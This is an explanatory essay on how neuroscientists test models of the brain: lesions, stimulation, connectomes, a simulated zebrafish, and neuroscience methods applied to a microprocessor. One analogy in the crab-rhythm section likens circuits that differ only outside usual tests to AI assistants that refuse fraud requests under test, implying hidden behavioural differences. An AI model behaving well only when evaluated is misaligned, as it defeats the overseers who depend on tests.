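Whether the brain uses the signals a decoder reads matters little to someone who needs only an accurate prediction. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues recorded from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute. About a quarter of the words were wrong, but such a device can still help someone who has no better way to talk.

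Encoding models also let researchers control neural activity in some ways. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used one to design images that drove chosen sites in macaque V4 more strongly than ordinary images did. Models also allow experiments to continue after an animal's death. One of the mice that Wang and colleagues modeled was killed so that anatomists could slice its brain and map the wiring, but researchers can still test its digital twin with new videos. Han and colleagues agree that predictive models are valuable for such applications, and that comparing predictions with recordings is a sensible first test of any theory, since a model that fails to predict the responses must be wrong in some way.

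In these examples, researchers read signals from the brain or change what an animal sees. Predicting what a drug or a small stroke would do means predicting the effect of changing the brain itself, which requires a model whose parts correspond to the brain's. Wang and colleagues' twin computes each neuron's activity from the shared core, independently of the other neurons. Deleting one neuron from the twin therefore doesn't affect the rest, whereas in the mouse it would deprive other neurons of input. The twin also leaves out inhibitory cells, because the researchers recorded only excitatory ones. Bertram and colleagues likewise argue that a twin needs enough internal resemblance to the brain to support conclusions about mechanisms or interventions. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that resemblance, as researchers found with models that predicted the activity of a simulated fish but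 did not recover its wiring.

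## Lesions, stimulation and wiring diagrams

Monkeys can learn to watch a cloud of drifting dots and report the direction of drift with an eye movement. While they decide, cells in a parietal area called LIP fire in a way that predicts the choice. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP with a drug to see whether the choice depended on this activity, and the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. When the researchers silenced MT, an area that responds to motion, the monkeys did much worse.

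Researchers could decode the choice from recordings of LIP, but they had to intervene on LIP to test whether the choice depended on it. The first answer was too simple, though. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) also silenced LIP and found that the monkeys' choices suffered at first, but that the monkeys compensated.

### What a lesion or a stimulus can show

If removing part of the brain changes an animal's behavior, then the behavior depended on that part in that animal, at that time, with the rest of the brain as it was. But the part may only keep other parts running, as a battery does in a calculator.

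If a lesion changes nothing, the damaged part may be irrelevant or may have a backup. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that both connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. Stimulating either area with a current triggers rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one area has only temporary trouble with these movements, while losing both causes lasting trouble.

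An experimenter who removed one part at a time would therefore conclude that neither area was necessary. To find backups, the experimenter has to remove parts in combination, and a worm with only 302 neurons has 45,451 pairs and more than 4.5 million groups of three.

Stimulation shows what a part can cause, which may differ from what it normally does. It is more informative when a hypothesis predicts a specific effect. Cells in visual area MT that respond most to similar directions of motion lie close together, so a weak current at one site excites mostly cells that respond most to, say, upward motion. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome found that such a current made monkeys report motion in those cells' preferred direction more often. If the current had only disrupted the area, the monkeys would have made more mistakes, but we would not expect the mistakes to favor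 that direction.

### Silencing a song area briefly or for good

Temporary and permanent interventions on the same part can lead to opposite conclusions about it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in zebra finches and rats.

An adult male zebra finch sings a learned song that varies little between performances. Neuroscientists believe that a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. A smaller area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much the same as before, so Nif appeared to be unnecessary for singing.

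The researchers then silenced Nif in five awake birds with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young birds or the songs of adults that have lost HVC. Nif therefore appeared essential. The drug probably had not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect.

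To find out what happened in the first two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif on that side, HVC's spontaneous activity fell immediately and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and by the third day HVC's activity during singing differed from its activity before the lesion by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

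The researchers propose that the sudden loss of input disabled HVC, which can produce the song without Nif once it has adjusted. They modeled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, so the chain itself holds the order of the song. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire, and it gets 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8 and stays silent, so the chain stops there. If its threshold gradually falls to 7, it fires again.

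In the simulations, after Nif was lost, activity slowed and often stopped partway, then recovered as the neurons adjusted. Real birds with Nif lesions also temporarily sang more slowly and broke off early more often. Otchy and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms of recovery.

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, with a precise sequence of paw movements. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. Yet in an earlier study, researchers destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats, and the rats still had the skill when they first tried the task again five to ten days later. They had not practiced in between, so they can't have relearned it.

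Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behavior needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behavior can't get elsewhere. Nif and motor cortex seem to be permissive for these two skills but may be instructive for others. Nif contributes to learning a song by imitation, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task.

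Brief interventions don't always have such side effects. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers shone 200-millisecond pulses of light on light-sensitive fibers running from Nif to HVC. The light changed HVC's firing in anesthetized birds but had no detectable effect on the song of four singing birds.

Recovery of a behavior is also poor evidence that its original mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the originals, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. Language models can also compensate for damage, within a single run.

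### A plan held in two hemispheres

A well-chosen set of interventions can reveal how parts work together. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember for about a second whether to lick left or right. During this delay, the firing of cells in ALM, a frontal area present in both hemispheres, predicts which way the mouse will lick.

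Hu and colleagues list three possible explanations. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity with its own internal loops, the two might hold redundant copies of the plan, or they might depend on each other to sustain the activity. These explanations suggest different results when an experimenter uses light to silence ALM for part of the delay.

| How the hemispheres hold the plan | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides | After cutting the fibers between them |
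|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with no exchange | That side stays blank, the other keeps the plan | Both stay blank | Each side still holds the plan |
| Only by working together | Both sides lose the plan | Both stay blank | Both sides lose the plan |
| As two copies, each able to restore the other | That side recovers from the other | Both stay blank | Each side still holds the plan |

The results fit the bottom row. When Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity collapsed, but after the light went off it quickly returned to where it would have been without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity that predicted the lick did not recover. In mice with a severed corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, each side could still hold the plan. Only the first column of the table separates all three explanations. An experimenter who watched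 only the animal's licking would have missed the recovery.

These experiments left open whether every mouse's brain is organized this way. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one. In many mice, each side kept its plan when the other was silenced, as Li and colleagues' account requires. But in some mice, silencing the right side had little effect on the left, while silencing the left also wiped out the plan on the right, and the plan then recovered poorly.

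This difference is hidden in the average across 79 sessions, where silencing one side reduced correct choices only from 84 to 77 percent. Chen and colleagues traced much of the asymmetry to the task. The mice felt an object with their right whiskers, so the left hemisphere received the stronger signal. When they trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry shifted toward the right hemisphere.

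The experiment can also reorganize the brain. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that silencing a frontal area on one side initially delayed eye movements toward the opposite side, with reaction times of 1.69 seconds instead of 0.89. After about four days of repeated silencing, the delay was no longer significant. Silencing both sides brought the delay back, so the other hemisphere had evidently taken over.

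The mechanism also extends beyond the two hemispheres to the cerebellum. In *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, researchers briefly disturbed parts of the cerebellum that communicate with ALM. ALM cells stopped distinguishing between the two planned licks and did not start again during the delay. A table like the one above can only exclude the explanations it lists.

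### One rhythm from many circuits

Even when researchers know all of a circuit's parts and connections, very different settings of those parts can produce the same behavior. The best-known example is a small circuit in the nerves that control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in sequence.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a model of this circuit with one cell for each group. They combined 150 sets of model cells, which differed in the strength of their membrane currents, with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or a little over 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range that physiologists had measured in real animals. Some of these rhythms were almost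 indistinguishable even though the cells and synapses producing them differed widely.

Different settings can produce the same rhythm, and the average of settings that work may not work itself. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. The average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, and their product is 6.25, so a circuit with those strengths fails. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the settings of many model neurons that fired in a similar way, and the resulting model did not fire that way.

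A simulation can show that different settings would work, but not that animals use them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models could answer this and considered the matter unsettled. In 2006, David Schulz and colleagues measured currents in identified crab neurons and found that some varied two- to fourfold between animals. That supports Prinz and colleagues, though real crabs may vary less than the model allows.

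Unusual conditions can expose the hidden differences. Lamont Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that the pyloric rhythms of different crabs respond similarly to moderate warming but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. These circuits behave alike in the conditions where researchers usually test them, like the two AI assistants that refuse every test request for help with fraud.

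### What a complete wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a complete map of the connections in a nervous system. John White and colleagues published the first one for a whole animal in 1986. They traced the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* through electron-microscope images of thin slices, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and several hundred direct electrical connections.

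Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used parts of the map in 1985 to explain why a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. They followed the connections from the touch-sensitive cells to a few neurons that could drive movement in each direction, then killed those neurons one kind at a time with a laser. The worms lost the responses that the wiring suggested they would. The map had left the researchers far fewer neurons to test, and killing them showed which of the possible routes mattered.

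For most of the worm's behavior, though, the wiring alone was not enough. The images didn't show how strong each connection was, and often not whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. The two exclusive-or networks described earlier show why this matters:

relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)

The two networks have the same wiring diagram, in which each of two inputs feeds the same two units and both units feed the output. With other weights and constants, the same six connections could compute "and" or "or" instead. Knowing which connections are inhibitory would distinguish the two networks, because the first has inhibitory connections from its inputs and the second has one to its output.

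A wiring diagram also leaves out signals that neurons send to cells they have no synapse with. Neurons release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift to these cells and change how they respond. Cornelia Bargmann argued in 2012 that a connectome therefore contains many potential circuits, and that these chemicals help determine which is active at a given moment.

Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) directly measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons and gives the sign, strength and timing of the responses they found. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy.

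Some of the difference came from signals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and some responses disappeared. The missing responses included some between neurons with no direct connection, and a few of these had taken less than a second in normal worms. The atlas also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

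An atlas of how neurons respond when others are activated can't replace a wiring diagram. If activating neuron A makes neuron C respond, the signal may have gone directly from A to C or passed through B. The connectome shows which routes exist, and further interventions, such as silencing B, can show which one the signal took. Activating neurons one at a time can also miss effects that require two to be active together, as with a unit that computes "and".

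### Adding the missing numbers to a connectome

Another approach starts with the wiring diagram and uses a computer to search for the parameters it doesn't specify. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tried this on the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. Their network has 64 cell types, connected as in the fly, and they used data on the cells' chemistry to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. They assumed that all cells of one type work alike, so a network of tens of thousands of neurons had only 734 unknown parameters.

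They set those numbers by training the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. The trained network's activity agreed well with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For instance, its T4 and T5 cells became selective for the direction of motion, as they are in the fly, although the training didn't specify which cells should be. The researchers trained 50 such networks, which didn't all reach the same solution, so the wiring and the task together didn't fully determine how the network worked.

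Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how large that ambiguity can be in theory. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to represent a brain with a known connectome. A second network, the student, had the same connection weights but different values for properties that a connectome doesn't reveal, such as how sensitive each neuron is to its input. They then adjusted these properties by training the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

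They found that giving a recurrent "student" network the same connectome as its "teacher" often does little to make the two behave alike. Small differences in the neurons' sensitivity can grow into quite different activity patterns as signals circulate. However, recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove most of the ambiguity, and the student then also reproduced the activity of unrecorded neurons.

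Knowing a network's connection weights makes it easier to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons from recorded ones, partly because fewer unknowns remain. A network of 1,000 neurons can have a million weights. If these are known and each neuron has just two unknown properties, only 2,000 unknowns are left. If the weights are also unknown, a model can match the recorded neurons and still get the unrecorded ones wrong, because many different sets of weights fit the same recordings. According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, the number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, which may be far smaller than the number of neurons.

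These two results are compatible. Lappalainen and colleagues had few unknowns because they treated all cells of a type alike, and they also had a good idea of the circuit's task. For most brain regions, nobody can specify the task as precisely as "estimate motion". They also found that their approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, as real neurons do. The theory assumes that the connectome gives the right weights and that the student's equations have the right form.

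### A simulated fish with known wiring

In a real animal, nobody can check whether a model fitted to recordings has found the true connection strengths. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) therefore uses a simulated larval zebrafish for this check. Real larvae turn and swim along with large moving patterns, a reflex that helps them hold their position in a current. The simulation has a body about 4 millimeters long, two cameras for eyes, simulated water, and a neural circuit based on studies of real fish.

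Lueckmann and colleagues modeled 36 units of this circuit, each representing a population of neurons. Eight units in the early pretectum receive motion signals from the eyes. They feed 24 units in the late pretectum, which respond to combinations such as outward motion in both eyes. These feed four command units that control swimming and turning.

An early unit's activity, h, follows this rule:

h(t) = (1 − α)·h(t − 1) + α·Φ(visual input)

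Φ turns the visual input into a number between 0 and 1. The update rate, α, is 0.01 when the fish is at rest and 0.002 while it swims, so the fish largely ignores the motion its own tail beats produce. After 100 steps with no visual input, an early unit keeps about 37 percent of its activity at rest and 82 percent during a swim. The late units' activity depends only on the early units at the same moment, so they have no memory of their own.

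The researchers showed the fish striped patterns that moved outward for both eyes, inward for both eyes, or inward for one eye and outward for the other (in two versions). They recorded 400 seconds of activity in total. They used three of the four conditions for fitting and testing, and kept the fourth for a final test. Each model predicted the activity of all 36 units over the next 256 milliseconds.

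The true circuit, used as a model, predicted activity almost perfectly when it was given the visual input. Without that input, it did worse than a trivial forecast that every unit would keep its current activity. This is because the circuit's activity dies away without input, whereas in the simulated fish the moving stripes kept it going. Someone who ranked models by how well they predict activity from past activity alone would therefore have rejected the correct one.

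They then used a language model to write candidate models as computer programs. At each step, the search picked an earlier program, the language model rewrote it, and the new program was scored on its predictions in the three familiar conditions. Each search could try up to 500 programs. The instructions included a warning that the test would contain new visual patterns, but the score that guided the search did not include any.

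In a second search, Lueckmann and colleagues added information about the circuit's structure, including a table of which early units connect to which late units. The table didn't include the strength of any connection or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

They compared the best program from each search, and the 50 best, with the true circuit. To measure a model's connectivity, they calculated how much a small change in each unit would change every unit one step later, then did the same for the true circuit and compared the results. They also switched units fully on and tracked how the activity faded. Activity ranges from 0 to 1.

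| Error | Best without structure | Best with structure | Median of top 50 without structure | Median of top 50 with structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Predictions, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Fading of activity, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fading of activity, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

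On familiar stimuli, the best program without structural information was nearly perfect and far more accurate than standard forecasting methods. On the new stimulus, its error was about 2,800 times larger. The program left out most of the early units' influence on the late units and included false connections among the late units. It could still make accurate predictions on familiar stimuli because a late unit's activity usually changes little from one millisecond to the next, so the program could predict the next value from recent ones without computing what the late units compute.

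The best program with structural information had a connectivity error more than 30 times smaller. One late unit, for example, receives input from seven of the eight early units, with weights of 1, 1, −1.5, 0.8, 1.5, −1 and −2. The researchers had specified only that these seven connections exist. Across the late pretectum, the fitted model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the connections' relative strengths.

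Lueckmann and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists judge models mainly by how well they predict responses to new kinds of stimuli or interventions. Their results support this but also show that testing on one new stimulus isn't enough. The typical top program without structural information had about 17 times less error on the new stimulus than the winner, but its connectivity was almost as wrong.

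Besides listing connections, the researchers specified which units belonged to which group, which visual signal drove each early unit, and that swimming changed how the early units updated. They also stated that the late units did not depend on their own past, which ruled out the false connections that the other search had produced. This structural information excluded more than three-quarters of the 1,296 possible influences of one unit on another, so the large drop in connectivity error partly results from what the researchers supplied. Recovering the signs and relative strengths is more impressive, because the search had to infer them from the activity.

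The winning program doesn't contain the circuit's actual equations either. The true rule for an early unit fits on one line, but the program approximates it with a small neural network that has two layers of 128 units. The program recovered which populations influence which, and how, but someone would still have to work out the simple rule from the network.

The connectivity measure has a weakness too. Lueckmann and colleagues calculated it with no visual input and with all 36 units equally active, at 11 levels from 0 to 1. Those states may be rare or absent in the fish's normal activity, so part of the error may reflect how the programs behave in states they were never fitted to. The best program without structural information also failed on the new stimulus, which is independent evidence that it had learned the wrong mechanism.

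The problem was also easier than it would be in a real brain, because the researchers could record every unit in the circuit without noise and gave the models the visual signals and the fish's swimming state. In a living fish, unrecorded cells and other senses also affect the activity. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy and incomplete recordings to future work. They expect to have a connectome soon for a real larval zebrafish whose brain activity has already been recorded. This would allow a first test outside the simulation, although researchers won't have that fish's true connection strengths to compare with the models.

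## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

The researchers who built the simulated zebrafish could check their models against its true circuit. Lazebnik had earlier used a broken radio for the same kind of test. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* he credits his high school mathematics teacher with the advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution.

### A radio and a robot

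The radio had about a hundred components, which Lazebnik thought comparable to the number of molecules in a reasonably complex signaling pathway. He argued that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a more complex one. He blamed the biologists' failure on their language. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules and include the quantities that matter, such as capacitance, so they can recognize an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Biologists, he wrote, put a favorite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows.

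Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) used a working machine in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*. They connected a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors to a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. Each sensor triggered electrical stimulation at a different site in the network. A computer recorded the order in which eight of the neurons first fired, used that order to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, and steered the robot away. The robot avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds.

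Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist who suspects that the network signals the obstacle's side by its overall firing rate, and who therefore counts all the spikes in successive 5-millisecond intervals, ignoring which neuron fired. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of such counts, and it correctly identified the side for about 90 percent of the rest. The computer that steered the robot never used the rate, though many physiologists would accept this result as good evidence for a rate code.

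An intervention could have exposed the mistake. Suppose the computer used only two neurons, A and B, with A firing before B when the obstacle was on the right and after B when it was on the left. Swapping their cables would make the robot steer into obstacles without changing the total number of spikes.

Ehud Ahissar, who reviewed the paper, also suggested that a suitable experiment could rule out the wrong theory. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which they had built around a single design principle. They were less sure that an evolved brain has such a principle. Even in the robot, they knew only how the computer read the neurons, not how the neurons came to fire in the order they did.

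### The chip and its textbook description

Jonas and Kording wanted a system that people understand at every level. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in neuroscience. Researchers can't tell whether their algorithms are useful because they don't have the data, and can't tell whether the data will be useful because they have no way to test the algorithms.

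Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had removed the packaging from several chips, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them determines whether current can flow between the other two. The researchers could use this map to simulate every transistor and wire accurately enough to run commercial video games.

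The study treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviors of the chip. A fourth game, Asteroids, was dropped because it didn't reliably produce a picture. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, and no one had reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so each game started up and ran by itself for ten simulated seconds.

Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It repeats a short cycle in which a fetcher gets the next instruction from memory and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which each store one byte. The arithmetic logic unit adds them, the result goes to a register or to memory, and the cycle starts again. This unit contains a byte-wide adder built from one-bit adders, each of which takes two digits and a carry and outputs a sum digit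 and a new carry. The one-bit adders are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

A good method should lead an investigator toward a description like this one. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every step without noise, repeat a run exactly, and change any part, so missing recordings could not explain a method's failure.

### Perfect simulation from the wiring

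The wiring diagram made the simulation possible, but it didn't explain how the chip works. To simulate the chip, a computer needs only the connections and a rule for how a single transistor behaves, which it applies to all the transistors over and over. Someone could run Donkey Kong this way without learning that the chip contains an adder.

To look for structure in the wiring, the researchers used a clustering method from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). The method groups transistors that connect to the rest of the circuit in similar ways, taking distance into account. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. One group consisted of transistors that hold data in step with the clock. Two others were mostly inverters, and another controlled when the three registers exchange data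 with a shared set of wires.

The 2014 paper treats this as a success because computer architects would recognize the groups. In 2017, Jonas and Kording called the result "superficially impressive". The method did find real differences in role among transistors of the same physical type. But the researchers needed the original schematics to say what each group did, and nobody has schematics for a brain. A list of roles also doesn't explain how the parts work together to add two numbers.

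### Lesions and the Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and then started each game. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first picture. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect by this measure, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

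By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor required only for Donkey Kong would count as a "Donkey Kong transistor." The researchers suggested this name as a joke, since they knew that the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use.

A fault in the adder shows how a general-purpose part can seem specific to one game. Suppose lesioning one transistor blocks the carry from the fourth binary column to the fifth. A game that adds 5 and 2 (0101 + 0010) as it starts up doesn't need that carry, so it gets 7 and continues normally. A game that adds 9 and 8 (1001 + 1000) gets 1 instead of 17 and may crash. The transistor does the same job in both games, and the lesion's effects differ only because the games did different sums before the first picture appeared. The first game might need the carry later in play, so a lesion that had "no effect" by the first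 picture may still have one afterward.

The researchers write that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. For instance, one program could add two numbers endlessly while another only copied a number from one register to another. A lesion in the fetcher or the clock would stop both programs, but a lesion in the adder would spoil only the first. An experimenter could locate the fault more precisely by changing the numbers. A lesion that spoils 9 + 8 but not 5 + 2 points to the carry out of the fourth binary column. The experimenter would have to record the answers, not just whether the program ran.

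Jonas and Kording did not try this on the chip. They point out that neuroscientists can rarely do the equivalent, because even a simple task usually requires an animal to use attention and several senses at once.

### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

For the next analyses, the researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's recent spikes against the brightness of the pixel just displayed to get a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some had a single peak, like a visual cell that responds best to one orientation. The paper shows five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting pixel brightness.

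The transistors' apparent tuning to pixel brightness probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game. If a program runs a counting loop while the screen is dark, the transistors in the counter will appear tuned to dark pixels. A physiologist who maps receptive fields can reduce this problem by choosing stimuli at random, but in the games the brightness was an output of the program.

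Jonas and Kording also measured correlations among 64 transistors during the start of Space Invaders. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent was badly wrong about how many would fire at the same time. Weak correlations can add up. If 64 units have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of their total is about four times what it would be without the correlations (1 + 63 × 0.05). Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects in neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. But transistors produce very similar statistics even though they interact in a much simpler way.

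An electrode in the brain can also record the local field potential, which combines the activity of many nearby cells. The researchers imitated it by averaging the switching within several regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly according to a power law. Some neuroscientists take a power law as a sign that the brain keeps itself poised between order and disorder, and take rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about how information flows. (The researchers admit that they had expected the chip to have much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.)

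These results show that a system can have tuning and rhythms without the mechanisms that neuroscientists tend to infer from them, though they don't prove that tuning or rhythms are meaningless in a brain.

### Granger causality

The researchers also tried to find out which regions of the chip influence which others. Granger causality is a standard tool for this. To test whether X influences Y, an analyst predicts Y twice, first from Y's own past and then from the pasts of both X and Y, and compares the errors:

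G = log(variance of the errors without X / variance of the errors with X)

If X's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and G is zero. Jonas and Kording used a version where both predictions also use the pasts of the other recorded regions. They applied it to the averaged activity of five regions: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator (the register that holds arithmetic results), and the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero).

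| Influence | Granger analysis | Design of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | Present | Present |
| Registers on accumulator | Present | Present |
| One part of the decoder on the other | Present in Donkey Kong | Absent |
| Accumulator on registers | Absent in Pitfall | Present |

G measures how well X predicts Y, and X can predict Y without influencing it. Suppose a random signal u reaches X after one step and Y after two. Then Y always equals what X was one step earlier, so X's past predicts Y perfectly even though the two are not connected. Including u in both predictions would remove the false link, but the analyst can include only recorded signals. The false link within the decoder could have arisen this way, since the same instruction reaches both parts and was not one of the five signals. The analysis can also miss a real influence if the system hardly uses it during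 the recording.

Even a correct set of arrows between the chip's parts would have left most of its computation unexplained. For example, an arrow from the registers to the accumulator doesn't show that the chip is adding.

### Matrix factorization

The researchers' earlier analyses covered single transistors, small groups or averages. To use the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once, they applied non-negative matrix factorization, which describes many recordings as mixtures of a few shared patterns. The recordings form a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step. The algorithm searches for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and make ‖X − WH‖² as small as possible. Each row of H is a pattern over time, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern in one transistor's activity. With the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1),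 a transistor with weights of 2 and 1 would have the activity (2, 0, 3, 1).

Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each pattern with 25 signals with known purposes. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

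These findings are correct, and the chip does have a two-phase clock. But the clock only sets the pace of the computation, and knowing when the chip reads from memory doesn't show how it uses the data. Besides, someone studying a brain has no list of 25 true signals to check the patterns against.

The method also favors signals that account for much of the activity, as the similarity measures in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments did. It picks up the clock, which affects transistors all over the chip, more readily than a single carry in the adder, which affects only a few. Because the method only adds patterns together, it can't represent a rule such as "on when exactly one of two signals is on".

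### Objections and replies

The work drew wide attention, and *The Economist* reported in January 2017 that tests had found the methods of neuroscience inadequate. Some scientists thought the comparison was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Unlike a microprocessor, a brain can respond differently from one occasion to the next and has a lot of redundancy.

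Jonas and Kording reply that many of the chip's differences from the brain should make it easier to analyze. The chip has one type of transistor, where the human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, and it is deterministic and far smaller. Redundancy in the brain would also make single lesions less informative, because a backup can hide the effect.

Other differences may make these methods work better on brains. A small processor sends almost everything it does through the same few circuits, so one part can contribute to every behavior, while parts of a brain may be more specialized. The researchers concede that tuning curves are arguably easier to justify in brains for this reason, though they suspect that the specialization is less neat than it looks. Lesions may also reveal more in an animal, because graded changes in behavior contain more information than whether a game starts. Benster's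 *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes experiments in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Some fish swam less vigorously, and others swam more often, even after losing cells in an area that supposedly supports swimming.

*Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?*, a post on Ulrich Dirnagl's blog, asks whether the basic mistake is to think of the brain as a computer. If so, a chip is a poor substitute for a brain. But the methods would be no more reliable, because an analyst can compute a tuning curve or a Granger score for any system whose activity varies over time, computer or not.

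Another complaint is that the study used the methods naively, and Jonas and Kording said themselves that they were checking the "naïve use" of these methods. The researchers who worked out how barn owls locate sounds and how flies detect motion combined several kinds of evidence, and each experiment built on earlier ones. Benster points out that the chip study also left out direct stimulation. An experimenter could set the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it works, then on a handful of transistors to identify logic gates, and then on a larger circuit such as the adder. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, so there are only 131,072 combinations to try.

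Jonas and Kording accept part of this. They think an experimenter might find the adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of one small region, much as physiologists study a slice of brain tissue. But they would first have to pick out the right 17 wires from all the others on the chip. This problem is worse in a brain because, as Benster says, we don't know what its modules are or whether it is organized in a hierarchy like the chip's.

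The chip also did nothing but start up three games. Jonas and Kording agree that this limited what they could find, because many of its operations left little or no trace in the recordings. The results therefore don't show that the same analyses would fail with better-chosen programs. But because Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip, the results are evidence against the hope that recording every cell will be enough.

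Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, argue that a hypothesis would have helped more than further data. Someone who suspected the chip does arithmetic could have predicted that it contains one-bit adders and searched for them.

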